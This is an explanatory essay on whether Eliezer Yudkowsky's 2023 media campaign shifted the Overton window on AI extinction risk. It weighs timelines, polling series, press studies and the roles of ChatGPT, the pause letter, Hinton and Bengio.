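# Did Eliezer Yudkowsky make AI extinction risk a mainstream subject?

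## What is claimed, and what happened in early 2023

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and AI researcher who has argued since the early 2000s that an artificial intelligence much more capable than people would probably kill everyone. For most of that time the argument circulated among specialists. In the first half of 2023, the risk of human extinction from AI became a subject for national newspapers, a White House press briefing and prime ministers' remarks. Yudkowsky made his case during those months on podcasts, on stage and in TIME magazine, and some people credit him with the change. Others credit the release of ChatGPT, an open letter asking for a pause in AI development, or warnings from scientists far better known than he was. Whoever gets the credit is usually said to have "shifted the Overton window".

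### The Overton window

Joseph Overton was senior vice president of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Michigan. In the mid-1990s, according to the Mackinac Center's *What Is the Overton Window* (2025), he wanted to explain to potential donors how an organisation that neither contests elections nor votes on bills could still influence policy. He arranged all the possible policies on a single issue along a line. For schooling, for example, the line runs from no government involvement to compulsory state schools for everyone. At any given time, a politician who wants to keep office can safely support only the policies within one stretch of the line, which Overton called a "window of political possibility". His colleague Joseph Lehman (2009), who built a presentation around the idea after Overton died in 2003, recalls that Overton drew the line vertically so that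 nobody would mistake it for the political left and right.

The window can slide, widen or narrow. Americans once outlawed alcohol nationally, but almost no politician would propose that today. Lehman writes that "policy change follows political change, which itself follows social change", and that few politicians shift the window by themselves. The Mackinac Center attributes shifts mostly to slow changes in values and norms, but accepts that events and persistent individuals can also cause them. Its example is Candace Lightner, who founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980 after losing her daughter, and whose campaign took decades. Under this theory, an outsider like Yudkowsky could move the window, but a shift within a single spring would be unusual unless some event had shaken the public or the public was already prepared for it.

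Pulse Uganda's *How the Politically Unthinkable Can Become Mainstream*, a reprint of a 2019 New York Times article by Maggie Astor, calls the Overton window "a description, not a tactic". It rejects the common view that the window is a method for making a demand look moderate by first demanding something more extreme. Overton thought that groups like his should persuade voters of the policy they actually wanted. Whether radicals help or hurt the moderates on their own side is a separate question, which researchers study as the radical flank effect.

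The term has also come to refer to opinions in general rather than just policies. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Trump and Sanders broke the Overton window* defines it as the acceptable range of public discourse. People who argue about AI mostly use it that way, to mean the range of positions that a public figure can take at a given time without others dismissing them as extreme. This loose usage tends to include two related but separate things, what people believe and how much they think about it.

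Belief here means whether people think advanced AI could kill everyone, and how likely they think it is. Salience means how much they think about the issue. A person can tell a pollster that AI might end humanity and then not think about it again. Salience can also fall while belief stays the same. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse* (2026) recalls the alarm of 2023 and then says that "we just stopped talking about the end of the world" as people took up AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. That could have happened without anyone changing their mind about the danger.

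What public figures can say without ridicule depends on how they expect listeners to react, so it can change even when nobody's private view does. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the web page for the one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023, explains that people found it hard to voice their worries and that the list of signatures was meant to create common knowledge that many experts shared them. The limits also depend on the speaker. When Stephen Hawking told the BBC in 2014 that AI might end mankind, he risked less ridicule than a senator facing re-election would have.

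### Yudkowsky and the events of 2022 and 2023

Yudkowsky, who attended neither high school nor college, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. According to MIRI (2024), the founders at first wanted smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute began working on how to make such a system do what its creators intend, which researchers now call the alignment problem. He started the forum LessWrong in 2009 and wrote hundreds of articles there about the danger. By the end of 2020, MIRI had conceded that its latest research push had "largely failed". On 1 April 2022, he announced that MIRI's new mission was "Death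 With Dignity" and put humanity's chance of survival at 0%. TIME (2023) reported that this was not an April Fools' joke. He had given up on anyone making the technology safe, so he set about persuading people not to build it. The New York Times (2025), in *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*, describes him as Silicon Valley's "doomsday preacher" of the past two decades.

The 2023 campaign does not seem to have followed a plan. Yudkowsky told TIME that he went on his first podcast that year expecting "to be a tiny voice shouting into the void, and people listened instead", and that he then "doubled down". MIRI announced its own change of strategy in January 2024, giving the reception of his appearances as one reason. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) calls public communication and policy change "our new top priority".

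The main events ran as follows.

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases the chatbot ChatGPT to the public. HISTORY.com's editors, in *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025), credit it with record-breaking growth for a technology product.
- 20 February 2023: Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, puts out *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), an interview of more than an hour and a half.
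- 14 March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4, a more capable model.
- 29 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, goes public with the pause letter, which asks for a six-month halt to training systems stronger than GPT-4.
- 29 March 2023: TIME publishes an article by Yudkowsky that rejects a pause as too little and asks for a worldwide shutdown.
- 30 March 2023: The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, an interview of more than three hours, appears. Glasp's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), a summary of the video, gives the date and a count of 1.8 million views.
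- 17 or 18 April 2023: Yudkowsky speaks for six minutes at the TED conference in Vancouver.
- 1 May 2023: The New York Times reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, has left Google so that he can speak freely about the risks.
- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement, which ranks AI extinction risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the signatories.

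Some timelines date the pause letter to 22 March because that date appears on the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter was under embargo at first, but the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says that someone shared it on social media too soon. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, published by Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, dates his signature to 29 March. The later date is the one to use for questions about public opinion.

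The order of events rules out very little. Yudkowsky's first podcast of the campaign came almost twelve weeks after ChatGPT's release and fourteen weeks before the extinction statement, so he could have helped to cause the later events but not the first wave of interest. The pause letter, the TIME article and the Fridman interview arrived within two days of each other, so a monthly poll or count of news stories cannot separate their effects. Commentators at the time did not try to separate them either. *Widening Overton Window*, a LessWrong discussion thread, opens with five signs of the change: press coverage of the pause letter, Yudkowsky's TIME article, his interview with Fridman, remarks by members of Congress, and a reporter's question about AI extinction risk at the White House.

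ChatGPT and GPT-4 also make credit hard to assign, because they probably influenced both the people giving warnings and the people hearing them. They made the public curious about AI, and MIRI reports that they also made some of its own staff more pessimistic. TED invited Yudkowsky only days before his talk, and he opened by citing the short notice as a sign of how fast AI was moving. According to Axios' *The global elite is excited and terrified by AI* (2023), the conference's early talks also included a ChatGPT demonstration by Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Most of the audience raised their hands when asked whether AI excited them, and most raised them again when asked whether it scared them, but it would be hard to say which speaker had scared them.

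On 23 March, Akash (2023) posted *The Overton Window widens* for people who feared looking strange if they spoke publicly about extinction risk. In about an hour of searching, Akash had found warnings in the New York Times, TIME, Vox and other outlets, along with statements by Bill Gates, Elon Musk and the heads of AI companies, and concluded that the window was already shifting. The pause letter and the TIME article came at the end of March, so they cannot have started this shift. The Bankless interview may have contributed, since it was a month old when Akash posted. The post's examples do not feature Yudkowsky, but one commenter reports that entrepreneurs and investors they know have increasingly referred to him as just "Eliezer" since Bankless.

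### Three versions of the claim

The claim that Yudkowsky shifted the Overton window can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support another.

The contribution claim is that Yudkowsky was one of the causes of the shift. For it to be true, something he did in the 2023 campaign must have changed what some people believed, how much they thought about the issue, or what they were willing to say in public, and those people must have been numerous or influential enough to count as part of the shift. Yudkowsky makes a modest form of the claim when he remarks that people listened. MIRI makes it too, writing of the "moderate success of our communications efforts" and of its surprise at how well the Bankless interview and the TIME article were received. The claim would be false if most of his audience already agreed with him and journalists and politicians picked up the subject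 elsewhere. Dozens of people could meet this low standard at once, and meeting it does not make any of them important.

The stronger, counterfactual claim is that without Yudkowsky the shift would have come later or been smaller. Counterfactual influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the person. Suppose, hypothetically, that a hundred legislators read the TIME article and spoke about extinction risk before the end of the year, and that ninety-five of them would have done so anyway once Hinton left Google. Yudkowsky contributed to a hundred speeches, but his counterfactual influence is five. If the ninety-five would have spoken six months later without him, he made the shift come sooner but not much larger. Counterfactual influence can also be negative. One commenter on *TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, who admires him and credits him with their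 career in the field, feared that having him as the movement's public face would be "devastating".

It is also consistent to think that Yudkowsky's 2023 campaign made little difference but his career as a whole made a great deal. ChatGPT, the pause letter and Hinton would all still have been there without the campaign. But if his whole career since 2000 were removed, MIRI, LessWrong and much of the early work on alignment would go too, and it is far from obvious who would then have been worried enough in 2023 to write or sign anything.

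MIRI has every reason to credit its founder, but its strategy update does not claim that the shift would not have happened without the campaign. It gives ChatGPT as the example of what shifted the Overton window "in a lot of groups", and says that the public statements of Hinton and Bengio "seemed pivotal", along with the extinction statement. This is the impression of people who were close to events but measured nothing. It still deserves some weight because it runs against their interest. *Statement on AI Extinction*, the LessWrong post that announced the statement, expresses the Center for AI Safety's hope that it will bring the risk "further into the overton window".

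Lichtenberg (2026), in the Fortune article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, disputes both the date and the cause. Lichtenberg holds that talk of extinction stayed mostly outside the mainstream until September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning that drew more than 100 million views. A nearly identical post by Jan Leike, on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, had drawn 6.1 million. Lichtenberg attributes the difference to timing, above all to a public backlash against data centres that had built up during 2026. The article does not mention Yudkowsky, though that is not an argument against him. But if much the same message can reach a far larger audience two years later, the state of the audience matters a good deal, and that counts against any account of 2023 that rests on one man's eloquence.

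People disagree about when the subject became mainstream partly because they are watching different speakers. Lichtenberg looks for elected politicians talking about it openly. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, describes a 2023 Senate forum that Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, began by asking everyone for their "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. Evidently a senator could ask invited experts about the risk some years before many senators wanted to campaign on it.

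The remedies claim is that Yudkowsky widened the range of remedies people could discuss, from a pause to a worldwide shutdown. It concerns policy, so it is the claim closest to Overton's original idea. The pause letter asked for a six-month pause, with a government moratorium if the companies would not agree. Yudkowsky's TIME article asked for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, under an international agreement backed by force. The claim is true only if public figures who proposed such a thing before the spring of 2023 risked being dismissed as cranks, later figures could propose it and keep their standing, and some of that change was due to Yudkowsky.

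There is decent evidence that the range widened. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause. In 2025 it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and its site now shows 134,015 signatures. Lichtenberg reports that by September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development and a former British Treasury minister was calling for an international treaty. Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, doubts that AI is on course to cause extinction, but judged the proposals in Yudkowsky's 2025 book worth serious consideration. Yudkowsky and Soares report his endorsement in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction*, on the book's website, which is unlikely to include unfavourable opinions.

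The link back to Yudkowsky is weaker. The Future of Life Institute might have moved from calling for a pause to calling for a prohibition because he had made the stronger demand respectable, or because two more years of AI progress had alarmed it. The signature count would be the same either way. Records of people explaining why they came to support a ban, or of politicians naming him as the source of the proposal, would help.

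## Whether public opinion moved, and when

All three versions of the claim assume that something shifted in 2023. If public opinion was part of that shift, polls should show it, but only where pollsters asked the same question before and after.

Few polls have repeated the same question about AI risk over time. The Monmouth University Poll (2023) repeated a question from April 2015 in a telephone survey of American adults in late January 2023. In Britain, YouGov (2023) has tracked since 2016 which events people pick as the likeliest causes of human extinction. A separate American series from YouGov (2023) starts on 3 April 2023. *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports a fourth series, by the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns for caution about AI. It asks Americans on the survey site Prolific to list three events that could cause human extinction within a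 century, and counts how many mention AI without being prompted.

| Pollster | What the figure measures | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University Poll, US | Very or somewhat worried that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence | April 2015: 44% (1,005 people); January 2023: 55% (805) |
| YouGov, Britain | Picked robots or AI among up to three likeliest causes of extinction | 2016: 5%; February 2022: 7%; June 2023: 17% |
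| Existential Risk Observatory, US | Named AI unprompted among three possible causes of extinction | December 2022: 7%; April 2023: 12%; April 2024: 15%; December 2025: 24%; later in 2026: 34% (about 300 people a round) |
| YouGov, US | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 3 April 2023: 46% (20,810); 20 November 2023: 43% (1,989); March 2025: 37%; June 2025: 43% (1,112) |

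### Before and after the spring of 2023

The 11-point rise in Monmouth's polls came before the 2023 campaign. Interviewing for the second poll ended on 30 January, three weeks before the Bankless interview. Even if the 2015 poll had the same 5.7-point margin of error as the later one, the rise would be hard to explain by chance. It could have happened at any time in the nearly eight years between the polls, though, and ChatGPT had already been out for two months when the second one ended. Six in ten respondents had heard of products like it. But people who had heard a lot about recent AI developments were about as worried as people who had heard little or nothing, which is slight evidence against the idea that ChatGPT news had frightened them. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good hardly changed, from 42% in 2015 to 41% in 2023.

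The British figure more than doubled between February 2022 and June 2023, but that interval contains every candidate cause, from ChatGPT to the extinction statement. The last survey also appeared within days of the statement's headlines, so it may have caught a brief peak. The share of Britons who thought extinction likely in their own lifetime stayed at around one in ten, so fear of extinction in general did not grow. YouGov also asked whether the government should make realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI. Support rose from 27% in 2016 to 44% in 2022 and 64% in 2023, so nearly half of the increase came before ChatGPT.

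YouGov's American series starts five days after TIME published Yudkowsky's article, so it can't show what the article changed. The nearest thing to a baseline is the unprompted question, for which a more detailed post by the Existential Risk Observatory gives 6.9% in December 2022 and 12.3% in April 2023 (about 43 of 350 people). The group suggests that coverage of ChatGPT may explain the rise, and at least 80% of the April participants knew of the chatbot. But they could equally have come across the pause letter, the TIME article or the Bankless interview, which all appeared between the two surveys. ChatGPT came out on 30 November, so it may already have raised the December figure.

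One American poll, by Public First, dates from 19 March 2023, between the Bankless interview and the pause letter. It appears in AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list of 45 surveys that the research group updated until January 2024. AI came sixth of seven dangers when people said how much each worried them, and last when they judged which could bring down civilisation. The questions differ from YouGov's, so the two polls cannot show whether opinion changed between March and April.

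The evidence after 3 April is better, and it shows very little change. When YouGov (2023) repeated the question in November, concern was three points lower and the share who were not concerned had risen from 40% to 47%. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked more than 2,400 Americans in April how much they worried about AI in daily life, and asked a similar number the same question in early June. Between the two surveys, Hinton left Google and the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement. According to AI Impacts, the share who did not worry at all fell from 27% to 24%, the share who worried a fair amount rose from 21% to 24%, and the other answers stayed the same. In YouGov's polls, support for a six-month pause was 58% in April, 56% in June and 58% in August.

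AI Impacts records that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023. But that includes concern about jobs, fraud and everything else people dislike about AI.

American concern about extinction later fell and then recovered. YouGov (2025) found 37% concerned in March 2025 and 43% in June, the same as in November 2023. The larger change came afterwards, among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, puts concern at 61% among liberals, up from 42% in 2023, and at 44% among conservatives, compared with 45% in 2023. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar party divide, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious. Yudkowsky's argument has no special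 appeal to liberals, so this looks more like party politics than a delayed effect of his 2023 campaign. The Existential Risk Observatory guesses that the jump it found from 24% to 34% was caused by faster AI progress and a summer of news about misbehaving AI systems.

### What "concerned" means

In April 2023, measures of Americans' fear of extinction from AI varied widely with the question asked. YouGov found that 46% were concerned about it. Rethink Priorities asked how likely people thought it was, and 22% considered it at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% within ten. Asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. In their daily lives, 72% worried about AI's effects only a little or not at all. Rethink Priorities points out that a "concerned" respondent may think the event is probable, think it would be terrible if it happened,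 or feel anxious about it.

YouGov also had doubts about its own question. Critics complained that the first poll had primed people by telling them about a letter warning of "profound risks to society and humanity" just before asking it. Between 7 and 11 April, YouGov ran a new poll of 1,000 citizens. It asked first about human extinction from any cause, asked about the pause later, and let respondents answer that AI could not possibly cause extinction. The result was again 46%, so the order of the questions did not explain the first result.

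The same poll gives other reasons not to take the 46% too literally. A quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end the human race. Before the pollsters named any cause, only 43% were concerned about extinction, fewer than were concerned about AI alone. People reporting settled beliefs would not answer this way, since anyone who fears extinction by AI also fears extinction. Simply mentioning a danger seems to produce some of the concern.

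The polls also conflict on which age groups are worried. Monmouth found that 61% of people aged 55 and over were worried, compared with 46% of those under 35. Ten weeks later, YouGov found the reverse, with 30% of people aged 65 and over concerned, compared with 60% of those under 30. It seems unlikely that opinion reversed so quickly. Monmouth polled by telephone and YouGov used an online panel, which may explain part of the difference.

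Polls taken within months or a year of each other gave very different results. According to AI Impacts, half of respondents to a 2017 Morning Consult poll agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat, yet a year later respondents to another survey ranked AI near the bottom of 15 global risks. In March 2023 the median respondent to a Public First poll, choosing from six options, put the chance of extinction from AI within a century at 1%. In June the median answer in a Rethink Priorities survey was 15% by 2100. Since answers to Rethink's question about daily worry hardly changed that spring, most of the gap probably comes from how the questions were asked.

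The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June. Of these, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Most of the voters who expected extinction therefore left AI out of their top two.

Four months later, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put concern at 73%. The alarming news of September 2026 may have raised the figure somewhat, but Quinnipiac's question also used a much weaker proposition, that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Someone who gives extinction a 2% chance can truthfully tell Quinnipiac that they are concerned and tell The Argument that extinction is unlikely. The difference between Quinnipiac's 73% and YouGov's 46% from 2023 can't be read as a trend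 either, because the two polls asked different questions.

### The press and Parliament

News coverage changed much faster than opinion. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) covers 5,846 articles from 18 popular English-language news sites, published in the six months on either side of ChatGPT's release. Attention to AI rose tenfold after the release, and the coverage came to associate AI more closely with dangers and risks. The study excludes paywalled papers such as the New York Times and does not try to prove that ChatGPT caused these changes.

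In that study, "danger" covers much more than extinction. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that articles about short-term risks multiplied in the Swedish press after ChatGPT, while articles about long-term risks increased only modestly. Most articles made no argument about risk. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorts news coverage by the kind of harm it describes. Existential risks featured in 6.7% of the North American sample and 9.0% of the European one, while harms to society featured in about half of the North American articles.

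But newspapers had been writing about extinction for some time. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched a news database for articles that mention both AI and "existential risk" and found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, with a clear increase from about 2017. About 200 were in British papers. Nerlich's survey of the British articles features Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, the astronomer Martin Rees and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then Hinton in 2023, but does not mention Yudkowsky. The survey covers only one country and one search phrase, but it suggests that British readers met the idea through other people.

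The Conversation's *How apocalypse became a secular as well as religious idea* counts articles since 1980 in the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post that use the word "apocalypse" or "apocalyptic". AI was almost absent from them until 2015, and in 2023 it overtook nuclear war for the first time. Because the count is annual, it cannot show whether AI did so before or after Yudkowsky's TIME article. Techdirt's *2023*, a critical account of the year's coverage, describes a competition for ever more alarming headlines after a New York Times reporter's unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, leading up to TIME's June cover, "The End of Humanity". The Times published the Bing story in February, a few days before the Bankless interview.

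Parliament took up the subject some months after the press. The Conservative MP Matt Warman opened a debate on 29 June 2023 and called it extraordinary that the House had never held a general debate on AI, according to the House of Commons' *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). On 24 July a speaker in the House of Lords said that questions of existential risk had "resurfaced", according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th July 2023* (2023). Two debates don't show how often the subject was mentioned each month, and because both took place after all the events of the spring, they can't help show which of those events moved opinion.

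### Was the public worried already?

Perhaps the public had been worried for years, and in 2023 scientists, executives and politicians felt freer to voice their own concerns. Monmouth's 44% in 2015 fits this account, as does the fact that concern did not rise after April 2023. HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter* reports that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told the New York Times that the extinction statement was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. Heaven's *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* lists the heads of leading AI companies, a California congressman and a former president of Estonia among those who had gone public by June. They had some reason for their earlier caution. Nerlich recalls that when Rees and others founded a centre for the study of existential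 risk at Cambridge in 2012, some tabloids called it the centre for "Terminator studies".

But people mostly expressed the older worry when a pollster mentioned AI and extinction together. When the Existential Risk Observatory asked participants in December 2022 to name dangers themselves, only 7% named AI. That share had nearly doubled by April, and the share of Britons who picked AI from a range of causes more than doubled over a longer period. So AI did come to mind somewhat more readily as a cause of extinction. But the polls show little sign of a shift in 2023 in how many people agreed that AI was dangerous when asked directly.

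Hawking and Musk had already warned of human extinction in the mid-2010s, and newspapers reported their warnings respectfully. But many of the people who joined them in 2023 built AI systems or held elected office, and had more to lose.

The apocalypse count cites research by the political scientists Christopher Wlezien and Stuart Soroka, who argue that the media reflect public opinion more than they direct it. That would be consistent with the idea that the public was ahead of its leaders, but it fits the timing badly. Coverage of AI grew tenfold in six months, and no poll shows the public's fears growing nearly that fast.

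Rethink Priorities' April poll is a rough test of whether ordinary people were hiding their fears. If they were, they should have underestimated how many others shared them. But 9% of Americans thought extinction from AI within ten years was at least moderately likely, while the median guess at that share was 13% and the average guess was 18%. Rethink Priorities interprets this cautiously, because respondents may have understated their own belief or overestimated other people's. The poll also came after weeks of headlines about the pause letter. An AI executive deciding whether to speak in 2022 would have worried about the reactions of colleagues, investors and journalists, which a survey of the general public can't measure.

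## What can be traced to Yudkowsky and what to the other causes

Transcripts, interviews and participants' own accounts can sometimes show why a reporter asked a particular question or a scientist signed a particular letter, which public polls can't. But people are not always right about what changed their minds.

### The TIME article

Yudkowsky wrote his TIME article in response to the pause letter, which he had declined to sign. When Business Insider covered the article, the letter had 1,125 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the article's main passages. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI.

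Yudkowsky argued mainly that a six-month pause was too short. Researchers had needed more than 60 years to get from the first proposals for artificial intelligence to the systems of 2023, and he thought making a superhuman system safe could take at least half as long. By "safe" he meant only that it would not kill everyone. In other fields people can learn from a failed attempt and try again, but he argued that a failed first attempt at this would leave nobody alive to do so.

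Yudkowsky wanted governments to stop all large training runs, everywhere and indefinitely, with no exception for militaries. Governments would shut down the big clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he said, other countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also thought nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was necessary to prevent large training runs.

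The article could have changed minds by reaching TIME readers who had never heard the argument. One commenter on the forum tested this by sending it to four friends outside AI and effective altruism. The first could not see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but deferred to experts who thought it possible and favoured drastically slowing development. The second understood the danger easily and wanted safeguards, but thought the article overwrought. Neither reaction amounts to support for a worldwide shutdown, and the first depended on knowing that experts were worried, which one man's article could not establish. A few friends of one forum member are also very weak evidence about TIME's readership.

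Much of the forum discussion was about the sentence on air strikes. Defenders compared the proposal to enforcing the ban on biological weapons, and pointed out that Israel had bombed nuclear facilities in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without starting a war. Critics replied that neither country had nuclear weapons, whereas China does. One reader, who said they were genuinely frightened of advanced AI, called the plan "absolutely insane" for anyone who put the chance of doom below 20%. Another feared that people who worked on AI safety would lose credibility with those who had begun to listen. So the demand that made the article newsworthy also divided readers who already took extinction seriously. Business Insider also led with the call to "shut it all down".

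There is also evidence that Yudkowsky's audience had already begun to change. One admiring reader commented under a copy of the article that the range of what seemed possible to talk about had shifted significantly over the past few weeks. Yudkowsky wrote that, according to his friends, people outside the industry reacted to first hearing of the risk by saying "maybe we should not build AGI, then". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do.) He contrasted this with 20 years of trying to persuade people inside the industry. If his friends were right, the public needed to hear the argument but did not need much persuading, and a less alarming messenger might have been as effective.

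### The White House briefing

The clearest trace of the article is in the White House transcript of the press briefing on 30 March 2023, the day after the article appeared. *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks* (Asher, 2023), a report for the Independent, gives the full name of the reporter who raised it, Peter Doocy of Fox News.

Doocy began with the pause letter. He told the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, that a thousand of the world's smartest people saw profound risks to society and humanity and wanted regulation, and he asked whether the government would regulate. She gave an ordinary policy answer, saying that the administration had published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights the previous October and that a "comprehensive process" was under way.

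He then quoted an unnamed expert from MIRI, who said that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked Jean-Pierre whether she agreed that this did not sound good. The transcript records laughter from her and others in the room, and she remarked on his delivery. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" he asked. She referred again to the blueprint and the process. When he asked whether President Biden worried that AI could become self-aware, she replied that the government was taking the matter very seriously, and then joked with him about how dramatic the quotation was. The next reporter, who wanted to ask about an American journalist detained in Russia, apologised for raising "a little more serious topic".

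This is good evidence that Yudkowsky contributed. Within about a day of his article's publication, Doocy had quoted it to ask the American government about human extinction on the record, and the pause letter alone would not have supplied that quotation. But Doocy asked about the letter first, so AI would have come up without the article. The laughter suggests that extinction was still outside the Overton window in that room, or at best on the edge. Some of it was about Doocy's manner, but even he felt he had to concede that the idea sounded crazy.

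The letter received an answer about policy, while the article was met with a joke. News readers may not have realized that these were separate documents. Asher quotes MIRI's expert and then immediately describes Jean-Pierre as responding to "the letter from the institute", which makes it sound as though MIRI wrote the pause letter.

### ChatGPT

ChatGPT reached a million users in as little as five days (Bove, 2023, *OpenAI founder Sam Altman says he can imagine ways that ChatGPT 'breaks capitalism'*). People who used it could see for themselves that computers could write fluently about almost anything. One commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* reported that friends and relatives outside effective altruism had grown visibly more worried over the previous few months. The commenter thought anyone who had tried ChatGPT would see the danger in combining a powerful, poorly understood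 technology with rapid progress and little regulation.

Most people used ChatGPT for things like homework and dinner recipes, which didn't suggest a risk of extinction. Someone still had to connect capable AI with that risk. In a comment on *Statement on AI Extinction*, a signatory of the statement credits ChatGPT with making it acceptable to say that AI could be very capable, and the statement with making it acceptable to talk about extinction risk.

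The years before ChatGPT suggest how much the product mattered. In 2016 President Obama discussed *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of AI, with the magazine WIRED. An Obama administration report on AI that year cited papers by MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute. But the report also adopted the prevailing expert view that general AI was at least decades away, and an official who accepted that view had no reason to act. MIRI's argument had reached the White House seven years before Doocy raised it there, and little followed. By 2023 the argument was much the same, but millions of people had tried the technology.

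### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had known about AI's possible dangers for years, and both say they spoke up in 2023 mainly because of the technology's progress. Fortune (2023) reports that Hinton, on leaving Google, warned in a New York Times interview that companies were racing toward danger with tools like ChatGPT, and that he could not see how to stop "bad actors" from misusing them. He explained in the interview that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even further, but no longer did. Shortly after signing the pause letter, Bengio wrote that he would probably not have signed one a year earlier, and gave AI's unexpected acceleration as his reason.

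Neither explanation involves Yudkowsky's podcasts or his article. Both men had every opportunity to mention them, which is strong evidence that the 2023 campaign didn't produce the two most influential converts. An older influence is still possible. The belief that superhuman AI is near becomes frightening only when combined with the belief that people might lose control of it, and both men must have got the second belief from somewhere. Bengio has said that before ChatGPT he read *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, but didn't take its warning fully to heart.

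Their effect on other people is easier to understand than Yudkowsky's. A listener could take Hinton's fear seriously without following any argument about superhuman minds, just by knowing that he had helped invent the technology and had just quit a job at Google to talk about it.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute approached hundreds of leading researchers and people in the industry weeks before publishing the pause letter, so that it would come out with their names on it. Struckman and Kupiec report in *Why They're Worried* (2023) that the letter gained more than 50,000 signatures in under two months, and judge that it "helped make risks in AI almost as mainstream as AI itself".

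Struckman and Kupiec were students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and wrote their paper for a course there. To find out why experts had signed, they emailed 143 people, mostly early signatories. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories in person. A large majority did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong, but expected the letter to make an impact because of who else was signing.

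The signatories worried about disinformation, fraud, lost jobs, weapons and the power of a few large companies. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was angry about the treatment of content moderators in Kenya. The software researcher James Koppel, one of the few whose main concern was extinction, argued that even a 1% chance of eradicating humanity was reason enough not to build powerful AI. The signatories all wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, called the letter "the only way to attract the attention that we have attracted".

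The sample is small, and it consists of people who both signed early and answered an email from a student. Still, they had no obvious reason to understate their fear of extinction to interviewers who asked about it directly. The letter therefore seems to have attracted signers with many different complaints about AI, although its text warned of losing control. That limits what it shows about expert belief in extinction risk, but it may not have reduced the letter's effect on the public. Newspaper readers saw more than a thousand names and had no way of knowing that some of the signatories disagreed with most of the letter.

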